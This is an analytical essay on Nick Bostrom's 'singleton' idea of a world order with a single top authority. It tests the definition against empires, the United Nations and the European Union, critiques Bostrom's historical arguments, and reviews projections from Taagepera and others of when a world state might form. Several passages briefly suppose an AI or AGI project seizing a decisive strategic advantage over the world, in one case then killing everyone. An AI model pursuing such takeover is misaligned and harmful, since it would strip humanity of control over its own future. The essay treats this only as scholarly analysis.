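# Singleton or many powers: whether history and AI point toward a single global authority

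## What is a singleton, and what would count as one?

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no independent rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He first used it for world orders in informal remarks in 2002, then developed the idea in a short note, *What is a Singleton?* (2005).

No such order has ever existed. Close to two hundred states share the planet today, and none has a superior that can reliably make it obey. But people have long proposed a common authority over states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, medieval thinkers wanted a single monarch or emperor above all lesser rulers, while modern proponents mostly favour gradual reform toward a world federation or a "cosmopolitan democracy" and would keep separate states. Bostrom's concept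 covers all of these arrangements, as well as worlds that nobody would describe as having a government, including some in which an AI system holds the top position.

### The two powers

According to Bostrom, a singleton could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton need not use these powers, so an authority that could redraw every border on Earth but never did would still qualify. The definition excludes a world council whose orders most states ignored.

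A singleton's domain has to include everyone within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were close enough to challenge it. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. No independent colonies exist yet, so the relevant domain for now is the Earth.

A singleton need not be permanent by definition. Bostrom raised permanence separately, as something that surveillance and other security technologies might make possible. The first power does suggest permanence, because an agency that can defeat every threat has a good chance of lasting, and if one did collapse, a critic could reply that it had never been a singleton. It seems better to apply the definition at a given time, considering only the threats that exist then. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a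 singleton had formed until it was too late for the answer to matter.

### From a world republic to a moral code

The most familiar forms are political. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. Both would be world governments, meaning political institutions with the power to make and enforce law for all states.

A machine could also be a singleton if it were so powerful that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Discussions of this case use three terms from AI research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress that begins when AI systems do the research that yields better AI systems. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought,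 described it as a runaway feedback loop in an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*.

The people who control such a machine might hold the top position instead of the machine itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world against all opposition, and so becomes a de facto world government, even though nobody elected or chartered it to govern. Bostrom's own list includes a stranger variant, the "transcending upload", a human mind that takes over the world after being transferred to a computer and enhanced to superintelligence.

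Two of Bostrom's cases involve no ruler. In one, a moral code spreads until everybody follows it. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can identify and penalise those who don't, the holdouts do better by joining, so self-interest leads everyone to adopt it. If the code is also detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, Bostrom would count the result as a singleton. In the other case, convergence, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to hold basically the same values. Here the "agency" consists of the values together with everyone who holds them.

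None of these forms has to be uniform or oppressive, because the definition specifies how much power an agency has but not its goals. Like a liberal democratic state, a singleton could contain millions of people who pursue unrelated aims, and they or their elected representatives could decide its goals. A superintelligent machine might maintain only a few background conditions, such as security, and barely affect daily life. Bostrom warned against assuming that every singleton would share the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and micromanagement. *Singleton*, a LessWrong article by Altair, Davis and colleagues, accepts that a singleton could tolerate diverse forms of organisation within strict limits, but adds that it need not support a civilisation at all and could destroy one on coming to power.

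A singleton does, however, need a minimum amount of power. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, one participant suggested that a singleton could be a specialist, able to hold back certain evolutionary pressures and nothing else. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that he was not sure what a singleton with such limited capacity would mean. The 2005 definition supports his doubt. A singleton may use very little of its power, but it must have enough to stop its rivals and control the main features of the world.

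### Testing the definition on real powers

Scholars of international relations call the existing order anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. Anarchy in this sense is compatible with order, since states trade with one another, sign treaties and keep most of them. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a "semi-anarchic default condition" in which states have a limited capacity to police their own populations, the world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, and people and governments act from widely varying motives.

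An anarchic world is multipolar when it has several independent powers at the top and none can overrule the others. Many writers call a world with two such powers bipolar, but "multipolar" here includes that case because two are enough to rule out a singleton. A hegemon is the strongest power in a system and leads the rest. It can persuade, pay and threaten the others, and it often gets its way, but it cannot necessarily overrule them when they refuse.

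In 1925 the British Empire held close to a quarter of the world's land and people, but it lacked both powers a singleton needs. Britain could not prevent the rise of rivals, and had accepted parity with the United States in battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It could not levy taxes or assign territory outside its possessions, and even within them Canada, Australia and the other dominions largely taxed and governed themselves.

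The United States in 1946 is the hardest case, because it alone had atomic bombs but may not have been able to stop every challenger. In the discussion under Grace, one participant thought that the country could have struck Soviet cities with its first few bombs, built more while the Soviet Union was off balance, and then dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would probably have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. The second view takes better account of how few bombs there were, though alternate history cannot settle the matter.

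There were also political limits. *Superintelligent takeover*, an article in Dialogue Review, lists the moral objections to bombing twenty Soviet cities, the likely lack of public support and the enormous expense. The United States instead proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war, and Bostrom reports that even without spies it would have succeeded within another year or two. Even if the United States had an opportunity to create a singleton, it was not one itself, since it did not hold the second power either. It governed Japan and part of Germany as an occupier, but Soviet forces held much of eastern Europe.

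After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States was plainly the hegemon, but Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads and could still destroy it. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 over American objections. No foreign government owed Washington taxes, and the United States influenced borders through alliances, sanctions and occasional wars, without any general power to decide them.

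Almost every state belongs to the United Nations, but the organization has no army of its own, and any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto action against itself. It depends on contributions that governments may pay late or withhold, and it cannot reassign territory on its own. It therefore lacks both powers a singleton would need. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay on proposals for global institutions, distinguishes a softer "governance" from a full-fledged world state, and the United Nations is an example of the former.

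The European Union comes closer to the second power, though only within its region. Its law binds its members on trade, competition and much else. But the members still control most taxation and all of their territory, and they can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. The Union therefore cannot prevent a threat to its own cohesion, let alone one from outside. Even a fully federal Europe with its own army and treasury would be one of several great powers.

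### Why an agreement may need an enforcer

Bostrom is interested in singletons largely because they could help with coordination problems, such as an arms race between two states. Each state decides whether to build a new weapon. The invented numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's result first in each pair.

| | State B refrains | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
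| **State A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by refraining. A does better by building in either case, and B is in the same position, so both build and each gets 2. If both had refrained, each would have got 3. The states are worse off even without a war, because they have paid for weapons that leave neither of them safer.

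Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Many of them reserve "coordination problem" for situations in which the parties only need to settle on the same choice, such as which side of the road to drive on. Bostrom used the term more broadly, for any situation in which separate decisions leave everyone worse off than an enforceable agreement would. His examples range from arms races to a wasteful scramble for resources in space.

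A promise to refrain does not help much, because each state knows that the other could gain by breaking it. This is called a commitment problem. If an authority takes 2 points from any state that builds, then building while the other refrains yields 2 instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 from refraining. Building while the other builds yields 0, which is worse than the 1 from refraining. Both states therefore refrain, and each gets 3. Any penalty larger than 1 has the same effect, provided that the authority can detect the weapon and impose the penalty on a state that resists. The authority needs the two powers to do this.

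The table exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because it describes a single choice. Real states deal with each other for decades, can inspect one another's facilities and can retaliate in kind when another breaks an agreement. Bostrom partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Yet nuclear arsenals still peaked at some 70,000 warheads during the Cold War. States can therefore find partial solutions under anarchy, but Bostrom objects that they cannot do so reliably, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.

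### Does the concept cover too much?

If shared values alone can amount to an agency, the term "singleton" covers a world federation, a tyranny, a machine that hardly anyone notices, and two hundred separate republics whose citizens happen to agree. Life in these worlds would be very different. Predicting a singleton is therefore less informative than predicting a world government, because many more outcomes would make the prediction true. A world government requires a law-making body with the means to enforce its decisions on every state, and an observer could check whether one had appeared.

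The breadth of the definition also makes a singleton more probable. A forecaster might give world government a 20 percent chance, rule by a machine 20 percent and convergence of values 15 percent. If the forecaster treats these as mutually exclusive, they add up to a 55 percent chance of a singleton, even though each form is unlikely. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis, that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, is a forecast about all the forms combined. Evidence for one form need not support the others. The growth of empires and federations, for example, bears on world government but has little to do with whether cultures will come to share their deepest values.

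Bostrom acknowledged that the concept of a singleton is much broader and more abstract than world government. He argued that the term is still useful because all singletons share an essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems, and an intelligent species with this ability may develop very differently in the long run from one without it. This is a good reason to keep the concept, but it does not make the forecast any more specific, since a species that can coordinate may do so for admirable or terrible ends.

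It is also less clear that convergence would deliver the property. If both states in the arms race cared equally about the welfare of both, each would compare the combined payoffs, which are 6 if both refrain, 5 if one builds and 4 if both build. Refraining would then be best whatever the other did, and the problem would disappear without an enforcer. But two states can also share a value in the sense that each prizes its own security above everything else. Their values would then be identical in form, but the original payoffs would still apply and both would build.

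Convergence thus solves the problem only if the common values are impartial, or at least lead everyone to want the same overall result. Under the stricter test in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, humanity must behave "roughly like a coherent agent". A world of like-minded republics would pass if its members also acted together against a state that abandoned the shared values and began to arm. If they were unwilling to do so, their world would lack the first of Bostrom's two powers, however widely its people agreed.

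## Why does Bostrom think history points to a singleton?

Bostrom called the singleton hypothesis an open question, though his own opinion was that it is "more likely true than not". He gave his reasons in a few short paragraphs of the 2005 note and did not arrange them as a formal argument. Five premises capture them:

1. Human societies have organised at ever higher levels, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to multinational organisations, regional alliances and international bodies. If the trend continues, it leads to a singleton.
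2. New technologies may make central control easier. Examples are better surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, communications and AI.
3. A single agency may gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom. It could then stop others from catching up.
4. Support for a singleton may grow if only a singleton can solve certain global problems and if people become more aware of those problems.
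5. A catastrophe, such as a war fought with weapons of mass destruction, may speed up this growth in support. The League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars.

Bostrom also named two forces that could work against a singleton. As more of life and the economy moves online, wider use of cryptography may hinder singletons that depend on strong central control. And if the costs and risks of creating a singleton outweigh the benefits, "enlightened resistance" may make one less likely.

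Bostrom's case does not depend on every premise being true. The historical trend would be a reason to expect a singleton even if nobody knew how one would come about. A singleton could arise by dominance, if one power gained a decisive lead, or by consent, if support for one grew. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) overlooks the premises' independence when it says the hypothesis rests on two key assumptions, the first being that an AGI could set off an intelligence explosion. If that assumption were false, an AI project would be less likely to gain a decisive lead, but the arguments from history and from shared problems would be unaffected.

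Those other arguments have weaknesses too. People often fail to build institutions that they need, as Bostrom acknowledged in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed lower military spending, less overfishing, fewer trade barriers and cleaner air among the benefits that better global coordination could bring. Catastrophes have a mixed record of unifying the world. The world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, but neither body could overrule a great power, and the First World War also broke the Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires into smaller states. Much of Bostrom's case therefore depends on the historical trend.

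### Wright's theory of the trend

Bostrom cited the American journalist Robert Wright's book *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny* as support for the trend. In a zero-sum game, such as tennis or chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, the players' interests overlap, so they may all gain or all lose. Wright saw a repeated pattern in history in which new technologies make new mutual gains possible, and social structures then evolve that allow people to collect them (passage quoted in Ben's Book Blog, *nonzero logic of human destiny*, 2005).

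One of Wright's examples is the rabbit hunt of the Shoshone, a people of the North American Great Basin. Shoshone families spent much of the year foraging on their own, but a dozen or so families could catch far more rabbits by working together to drive them into a net hundreds of feet long. During the hunt, they followed a "rabbit boss".

Wright thought that this process fed on itself. The Carnegie Endowment's announcement of his Washington talk on the subject, *A Cosmic History of Globalization* (2001), describes a feedback loop in which more complex activities require more complex cooperation, so non-zero-sum games and social complexity grow together. Wright stopped short of calling the result certain. The book's publicity, quoted in Rule's *Game theory and human destiny* (2008), called today's interdependent global society "not quite inevitable" but "so probable as to inspire wonder".

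However, people do not always collect the mutual gains available to them. A review from the Independent Institute complained that Wright had little to say about the nature of game theory. That omission matters because an arms race between two states is also a non-zero-sum game. Both would gain by not building weapons, yet both build them. Even when people do collect the gains, they may not need a lasting authority, as with the rabbit boss, who lost his powers when the hunt ended.

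Wright did not claim that the process would end in a world state. According to *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, a review of the book in The Wilson Quarterly, its logical outcome is some form of global governance to deal with problems such as disease, terrorism and environmental destruction, but Wright was not arguing for world government. Bostrom needs to show both that people will organise on a planetary scale and that a single agency will end up in charge. Wright's theory supports the first claim much more than the second.

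### How Bostrom developed the argument

*The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which Bostrom published a year before the note, describes another problem that only a singleton might solve. Competition among future minds could favour those that work without rest and gradually eliminate play, art and perhaps consciousness. Bostrom argued that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a global policy that changes which traits succeed. This is a reason to want a singleton, but it makes one more likely to form only if people recognise the danger and can act on it together.

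Ten years later, in *Superintelligence*, he wrote that even if several powers emerged from the transition to machine intelligence, a singleton could still form afterwards and take the historical trend toward larger political units "to its natural conclusion". An endnote is more cautious, because the size of the trend depends on how one measures it. A hunter-gatherer tribe might have united a hundred people, and the largest states now hold more than a billion, so the largest unit has grown by seven factors of ten and needs about one more to include everyone. But the world held far fewer people in the age of tribes, and a tribe might have contained as much as a thousandth of them. Measured as a share of humanity, the largest unit may have grown by only two factors of ten, with about one still to go. That would put humanity two-thirds of the way to a single political unit, rather than seven-eighths,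 and Bostrom considered this second measure more appropriate.

In the book, Bostrom also argued from uncertainty. Machine intelligence would change the military, economic and cultural conditions that limit the size of states. He allowed that these changes might break up large political units, but suggested that the added uncertainty was itself a reason to think a singleton more likely. This reasoning works for someone who began by thinking a singleton very unlikely, since greater uncertainty raises the probability of unlikely outcomes. But Bostrom already thought in 2005 that a singleton was more likely than not, and from that starting point extra uncertainty is at least as much a reason to become less confident.

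Bostrom told the online magazine Big Think that a few decades of rising nationalism do not refute a trend that has run for millennia. This is a fair reply, but it also weakens his own case, because the largest political organizations he cites are recent too. The United Nations dates from 1945, and most regional alliances are younger. By the same standard, these organizations are too recent to support the trend, which without them ends at the nation state.

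### Can the trend be extended to one?

The upper rungs of the ladder also give the larger unit less power over its members. When a chiefdom absorbed several bands, or a kingdom absorbed several cities, the larger unit could usually command the smaller ones and punish them for disobedience. Most international bodies only help states to coordinate. The ladder therefore combines growth in the size of the units that rule with growth in the scale of human organisation of any kind. Organisation has already reached a global scale with the United Nations, and no singleton has resulted. To become a singleton, international bodies would have to acquire powers over their members, which is a different kind of change from the growth in scale that Bostrom described.

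Bostrom's list also leaves out empires. Many nation states are fragments of older, larger units, so the move to nation states often made political units smaller. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, a study of settlements and polities (independent political units) since the Bronze Age, acknowledges that the break-up of empires has increased the number of small polities in recent centuries. It treats this as partly masking a long trend toward larger polities, which it still finds in the succession of ever larger leading states, from the Dutch to the British to the United States. But these states were hegemons, and leading other states is different from governing them, so their succession is not a series of ever larger governments. According to *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, growth through larger hegemons seems to have "hit a wall", because no existing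 state is large enough to take over from a declining United States.

The evidence is stronger for the early steps toward larger political units than for the later ones. Chiefdoms and states arose separately in Eurasia and the Americas, so their emergence was probably not a fluke. The later steps offer only one case to learn from, because the hemispheres have shared a connected history since the voyages of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries.

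Nobody has observed the last step, from a few powers to one, either. The nearest precedents are regional. The state of Qin defeated the last of its rivals in 221 BC and became the only major power in the Chinese heartland, but it still had enemies on the northern steppe. Every large state so far has had outsiders to fear, trade with or conquer, and a world authority would have none. The fall in the number of powers from thousands to a handful is consistent with a further fall to one, but also with the number settling at three or five.

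### How much rests on "eventually"?

The singleton hypothesis has no deadline. *Upward Sweeps in The Historical Evolution* (2005), a conference paper from the same year as Bostrom's note, also sets no deadline for its forecast that the expansion of states will "probably eventually" produce a single world state. A forecast without a deadline can be very likely to come true even if the event is unlikely in any period that people plan for.

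Suppose, for illustration, that a singleton has a 5 percent chance of forming in each century until one exists. The chance that one forms within the first thousand years is only about 40 percent. But with a 0.95 chance of none forming in each century, the chance that none forms within 10,000 years is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent, so one is over 99 percent likely to form by then. Someone could therefore think world government is unrealistic for the next few centuries and still agree with Bostrom that a singleton will probably form eventually.

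The calculation doesn't use a historical trend. It keeps the chance at 5 percent throughout, and the result is nearly certain only because the wait is so long. But this works only if the chance doesn't shrink too fast. If it started at 5 percent and halved every century, the total would stay below 10 percent however long humanity survived. Evidence of a trend is useful mainly because it suggests the chance will hold steady or rise.

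A forecast with a deadline is much easier to prove wrong. In 1992 the journalist Strobe Talbott, who later became US deputy secretary of state, bet in Time's *America Abroad* that all states would recognise a single global authority within a hundred years. He too cited a long trend toward larger sovereign units. A third of that time has passed without such an authority, and the bet will be settled by 2092. Bostrom's hypothesis has no deadline, so it can't be proven wrong as long as intelligent life from Earth survives and could still form a singleton.

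### What could close the option first?

The long wait helps only if a singleton remains possible throughout. Extinction would end the possibility, and other outcomes might do so too. Call the chance of formation in each century *f* and the chance that a rival outcome closes the option *e*, and assume that both stay constant and that only one can happen in a given century. If neither happens, the next century begins in the same position. The chance *P* of ever forming a singleton is then *f* + (1 − *f* − *e*)*P*, which simplifies to:

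*P* = *f* / (*f* + *e*)

The numbers below are again invented.

| Formation per century (*f*) | Closure per century (*e*) | Chance that a singleton ever forms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% |

The probability depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both were a hundred times smaller than in the third row, the wait would be much longer, but the probability would still be 50 percent. On this model, anyone who agrees that the hypothesis is "more likely true than not" has to believe that formation is more likely than closure.

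History provides some evidence about formation but very little about closure. People could not record their own extinction, so no surviving history includes one, however great the danger was. Bostrom made a similar point about biological evolution in *Superintelligence*, noting that intelligent observers will find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if such planets are extremely rare. The rates of formation and closure may also change over time. A technology such as advanced AI could raise both at once, and the outcome might then depend on what happens in one dangerous century rather than over a long quiet period.

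Bostrom's own work describes several possible alternatives to a singleton. *The Future of Humanity* sorts possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Extinction would normally prevent a singleton, although the singleton hypothesis would still come true if a machine seized supreme power and then killed everyone. Recurrent collapse would mostly delay a singleton, because survivors could rebuild. A plateau would prevent one if the world settled permanently into an order of several powers. *Superintelligence* adds the possibility of an endless conflict that no side wins.

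Settling space could end the chance of a singleton even if civilisation flourished. The nearest other star is over four light years away. An authority on Earth would learn of a revolt there more than four years after it began, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need over forty more years to arrive. If the colonists could use that time to arm themselves, Earth might never regain control of them. They might still be near enough to threaten Earth, which would keep its government from being a singleton.

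Dispersal need not have this effect. A singleton that formed before the first departures could send out only settlers or machines that were certain to remain loyal. A later power might also find a way to conquer distant colonies. Colonies too far apart to affect one another could each form a singleton, which would make the hypothesis true, though hardly in the sense that a trend toward unity suggests. Dispersal threatens the hypothesis when colonies become independent early, while they are still within reach of one another and strong enough to resist.

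## Have political units grown fewer and larger, and when would the trend reach one?

Independent political units have become far fewer and larger over the last 5,000 years when measured by the land they hold, but when measured by population they had stopped becoming fewer by about AD 100. Scholars who have extended these trends into the future have projected dates for a single world state ranging from 2200 to 5300.

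The fullest measurements come from the political scientist Rein Taagepera. His *Size and duration of empires* (1978) lists the areas of the world's three largest states at intervals of 50 or 100 years from 3000 BC onward. His *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) extends the detailed record to 1995, adds population and uses a different way of counting polities.

### A count that allows for size

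A simple count of states gives Russia and Nauru equal weight, so a merger of two small islands would lower it as much as a merger of China and the United States. Taagepera used the effective number of polities instead, a count weighted by size that political scientists also apply to parties:

*N* = *A*² / Σ*A*ᵢ²

Here *A* is the total land area, *A*ᵢ is the area of each polity, and the sum covers all the polities. If four polities hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the land, the squares of their shares are 2,025, 841, 441 and 25, which add up to 3,332. The square of the total is 10,000, so *N* is 10,000 divided by 3,332, or 3.00. Land is as concentrated among these four polities as it would be among three equal ones. If one polity held all the land, *N* would be 1.

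Because the formula squares each share, large polities dominate the result, and a historian can ignore small ones that left no records. Taagepera tested this on a system with shares of 53, 17, 9, 9, 8, 3 and 1 percent, for which *N* is also 3.00. Someone who knew only the two largest shares could still get close, with 2.82 if they assumed that two equal polities held the remaining 30 percent, or 3.23 if they assumed that countless tiny ones did. A weakness of the measure is that it gives this system the same score as a world of three equal powers, although a world in which one polity holds 53 percent of the land is much closer to having a singleton.

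Taagepera counted as polities the coloured patches in historical atlases, because historians broadly agree on these even though no definition of a state fits all five millennia. He assumed that small groups held the blank areas. For total land area, he always used the Earth's dry land outside Antarctica, 133 million square kilometres.

### From perhaps a million polities to 24

Before the first states formed, around 3000 BC, the effective number of political units may have been as high as a million. Taagepera called this figure extremely rough. It is based on the assumption that people lived in groups of about ten, each with some control over 100 square kilometres, and he thought the true number might be ten times lower.

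The number then fell unevenly. It dropped to about 10,000 when the early empires of the Near East, India and China were at their height, and sometimes rose above 100,000 when they broke up. It never went below 8,000 before 650 BC or above 1,300 after 500 BC. The Mongol empire brought it down to about 30. Since 1800 it has stayed below 30, with a low of 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest. In 1995 it was 24.

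The largest political unit also grew from era to era, though today's largest is half the size of the British Empire at its peak. The areas below are Taagepera's.

| Date | Largest polity | Area (million km²) | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3000 BC | Egypt | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| About 500 BC | Achaemenid Persia | 5.5 | 4% |
| 750 | Islamic Caliphate | 11.1 | 8% |
| 1309 | Mongol empire | 24 | 18% |
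| 1925 | British Empire | 35 | 26% |
| 1995 | Russia | 17.1 | 13% |

In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the number of independent political units peaked at around half a million in 1500 BC. It had been rising until then because villages grew and split faster than chiefdoms and states could absorb them. By his estimate, the number has been falling for about 3,500 years, a small part of human history.

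### Extending the line to one

Taagepera fitted an exponential curve to the area data, meaning one that falls by the same percentage every year:

*N*ₐ = 1300 × e^(−0.0019 × *t*)

The variable *t* is the year AD, with negative values for years BC. The number falls by about 0.19 percent a year, so it halves about every 365 years (ln 2 divided by 0.0019). The fit has an r² of 0.90, so the curve accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in the data. Many steadily falling curves would fit a quantity that went from near a million to 24, so the high r² is weaker evidence for this particular curve than it seems.

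The curve reaches 1 around the year 3800, and Taagepera put the chance of a single world polity at that time at 50 percent. The actual number of polities has often strayed from the curve, but never by more than a factor of ten. A parallel curve ten times lower reaches 1 around 2600, so he thought a world state highly unlikely before then, even a short-lived one. By the same method, a world of two equal powers could appear briefly by 2200 but doesn't have an even chance until 3400.

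A curve ten times higher would reach 1 around the year 5000. Past deviations are therefore compatible with any date in a range of about 2,400 years. Taagepera drew the limits to contain past fluctuations, so the range isn't a calculated probability. A bigger upheaval than any in the record would exceed those limits.

For population, the fitted curve is *N*ₚ = 31 × e^(−0.0008 × *t*), which reaches 1 around 4300. The fit is looser, with an r² of 0.68, and the date depends heavily on the rate. A rate of 0.00075 would give a date of about 4580 and a rate of 0.00085 about 4040, yet any rate between them would round to 0.0008.

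The two dates should coincide, since a polity that held all the land would also hold all the people. Taagepera therefore built a joint model. Large polities tend to form where many people live, so population should be more concentrated than land, and the effective number by population should fall between 1 and the number by area. Lacking other information, he chose the geometric mean of these limits, which is the square root of the number by area. A pair of curves that follows this rule and stays close to both fits reaches 1 around the year 4000.

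The rule fits past millennia better than the present. For 1995, it gives an effective number by population of about 5, the square root of 24, but the actual figure was 15.

Taagepera returned to the subject in *More People, Fewer States*, a book with the political scientist Miroslav Nemčok. In the chapter *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) moved the area date slightly, to about 3700, and the population date by seven centuries, to about 5000. Combining these with estimates from the size of the largest states gave them 4600. The preceding chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, uses the largest states alone and gives 4400 by area, 5300 by population and about 5000 for the two together. There they judged a world state much before 3000 highly unlikely. In both chapters, they warned that "projections are not predictions".

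### Why the forecasts differ by three thousand years

Other scholars expected a world state much sooner. In 1967, Raoul Naroll gave it a 50 percent chance by 2200. One of his assumptions was that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which he saw no reason to expect to shrink or break up. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and its largest successor, Russia, kept about three quarters of its area. Taagepera remarked that someone could have made the same assumption about the British Empire seventy years earlier.

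In his first forecast, in 1978, Carneiro predicted a world state by about 2300. Chase-Dunn (1990), in *World State Formation*, reports that Carneiro based this date on the last two thousand years and thought a world state almost certain within the next millennium. Carneiro's later figures imply a much later date if the rate of decline is constant. The number of political units fell from half a million in 1500 BC to the 193 he counted in 2005, halving about every 310 years. At that pace, it would reach one around 4350.

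By 2005 Carneiro was less specific. He called the trend toward a world state irresistible, but in an interview printed with the lecture he said such a state would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands", if it happened at all.

The predicted date depends as much on the type of curve as on the data. In 1973 Louis Marano assumed that the area of the largest empire would keep growing exponentially, and found that it would cover all the world's land by about the year 3500. Taagepera's *Size and duration of empires* also tracks the largest empires but fits a logistic curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling. If the ceiling is all dry land, the curve approaches a world state but never reaches one. Taagepera concluded from it only that a world state was many centuries away.

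An exponential curve keeps falling after it reaches 1, but a populated world can't have fewer than one polity. The decline must therefore stop by the time it reaches 1, and the equation doesn't rule out its stopping earlier, for example at 5.

In 2004 the journal *Cross-Cultural Research* published an exchange on the question among Carneiro, the anthropologists Robert Bates Graber and Paul Roscoe, and a team led by Peter Peregrine. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, measured political integration rather than area or population. Using coded data on 289 archaeological cases, they found that integration had risen over 12,000 years along a quadratic curve, one that steepens at a constant rate. They extended the curve and judged that a world state would probably exist by the year 5000. They acknowledged possible problems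 with both method and theory, and subtitled the paper "An Exercise in Archaeomancy". No past society had the level of integration that a world state requires, so the forecast assumes that the curve continues beyond the range of the data.

Graber's *Is a World State Just a Matter of Time?* (2004) offers what its subtitle calls "a Population-Pressure Alternative". The title points to a problem with all these dates, which come from plotting a trend against time. Such a projection is useful only if whatever causes states to merge continues at its old pace. If the cause is crowding, for example, a world population that stopped growing could postpone a world state indefinitely.

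| Forecast | What it extends | World state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll (1967) | Historical empires | 50% chance by 2200 |
| Carneiro (1978) | Simple count of units | About 2300 |
| Marano (1973) | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera (1997) | Effective number, by area | About 3800 |
| Taagepera (1997) | Effective number, by population | About 4300 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) | Effective number, by area | About 3700 |
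| Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) | Effective number, by population | About 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) | Area of the largest state | About 4400 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) | Population of the largest state | About 5300 |
| Peregrine and colleagues (2004) | Scores for political integration | By 5000 |

The four dates from 2024 all come from one pair of authors working on one body of history, and they still span 1,600 years.

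### A few large jumps

Polities also grew less evenly than the smooth curves suggest. Taagepera found three sudden increases in size, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600, which he linked to the first cities, better ways of delegating power and faster communication. Between these jumps, growth could be very slow. In the late 1100s the world's largest empire, that of the Jurchen in northern China, covered 2.3 million square kilometres, less than half the area of the Persian empire seventeen centuries earlier.

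Chase-Dunn, a sociologist, objected to Carneiro's smooth curve on these grounds. He described the record as a staircase combined with a cycle, in which empires rise and fall and one only occasionally becomes far larger than any before it. If he is right, the date of a world state depends on when the next step comes and how high it is, and the average slope over 5,000 years is little help in predicting either. The gaps between Taagepera's three jumps were about 2,400 and 2,200 years, but two gaps are too few to date a fourth jump.

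Scholars disagree on the number of steps. Chase-Dunn and his colleagues call the episodes in which polities rapidly reach a new scale "upward sweeps", and *Upward Sweeps of Empire and City Growth* names five: Akkadian-Egyptian, West Asian-Mediterranean, Islamic, Mongol and Modern. Taagepera instead counted the Caliphate and the Mongol empire as peaks within his second phase, because their methods of rule seemed to him not very different from those of the Persians. He was also unsure about his third jump, because the British Empire was no greater an advance on the Mongol empire than the Mongol empire had been on the Caliphate. He accepted the jump because the number of polities no longer shot up again when empires broke apart.

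Regional history shows cycles even more clearly. Chase-Dunn reports that David Wilkinson counted about 23 "universal empires" and 32 systems of several competing states. Each universal empire had conquered every significant rival within its own network of regular political and military contact. The two forms alternated, and most of the state systems that a conqueror abolished eventually returned. One power has therefore replaced several many times on a regional scale, but this change has been as reversible as other changes in the size of states. Chase-Dunn suspected that some of Wilkinson's state systems were really two large empires, or one empire with a few neighbours, so competition among many states may have been rarer than Wilkinson's two categories suggest.

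### Population tells against the trend

The effective number of political units by population fell from about a thousand at the start of the record to about 5 around AD 100. It reached 5 again after 1800, then rose to 15 by 1995. Taagepera called it essentially stationary since AD 100. His fitted curve slopes downward throughout this period, but mainly because the number fell so far in the first three thousand years. The curve gives 29 for AD 100 and 6 for 1995, when the real figures were about 5 and 15. A curve fitted to the last nineteen centuries alone would give no reason to forecast a world state at any date.

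China accounts for much of this. Whenever its core lands were united, it was by far the most populous polity, and the territory of present-day China held about 35 percent of humanity in AD 200 and 37 percent in 1800. By 1995 its share had fallen to 21 percent because populations elsewhere had grown faster. The effective number can therefore rise without any state breaking up.

Bostrom prefers to measure the trend by the largest political unit's share of the world's population. If Taagepera's figures are right, nearly all of the growth in that share happened in ancient times. The largest political unit today has a smaller share than the largest one had at several times in the past two thousand years.

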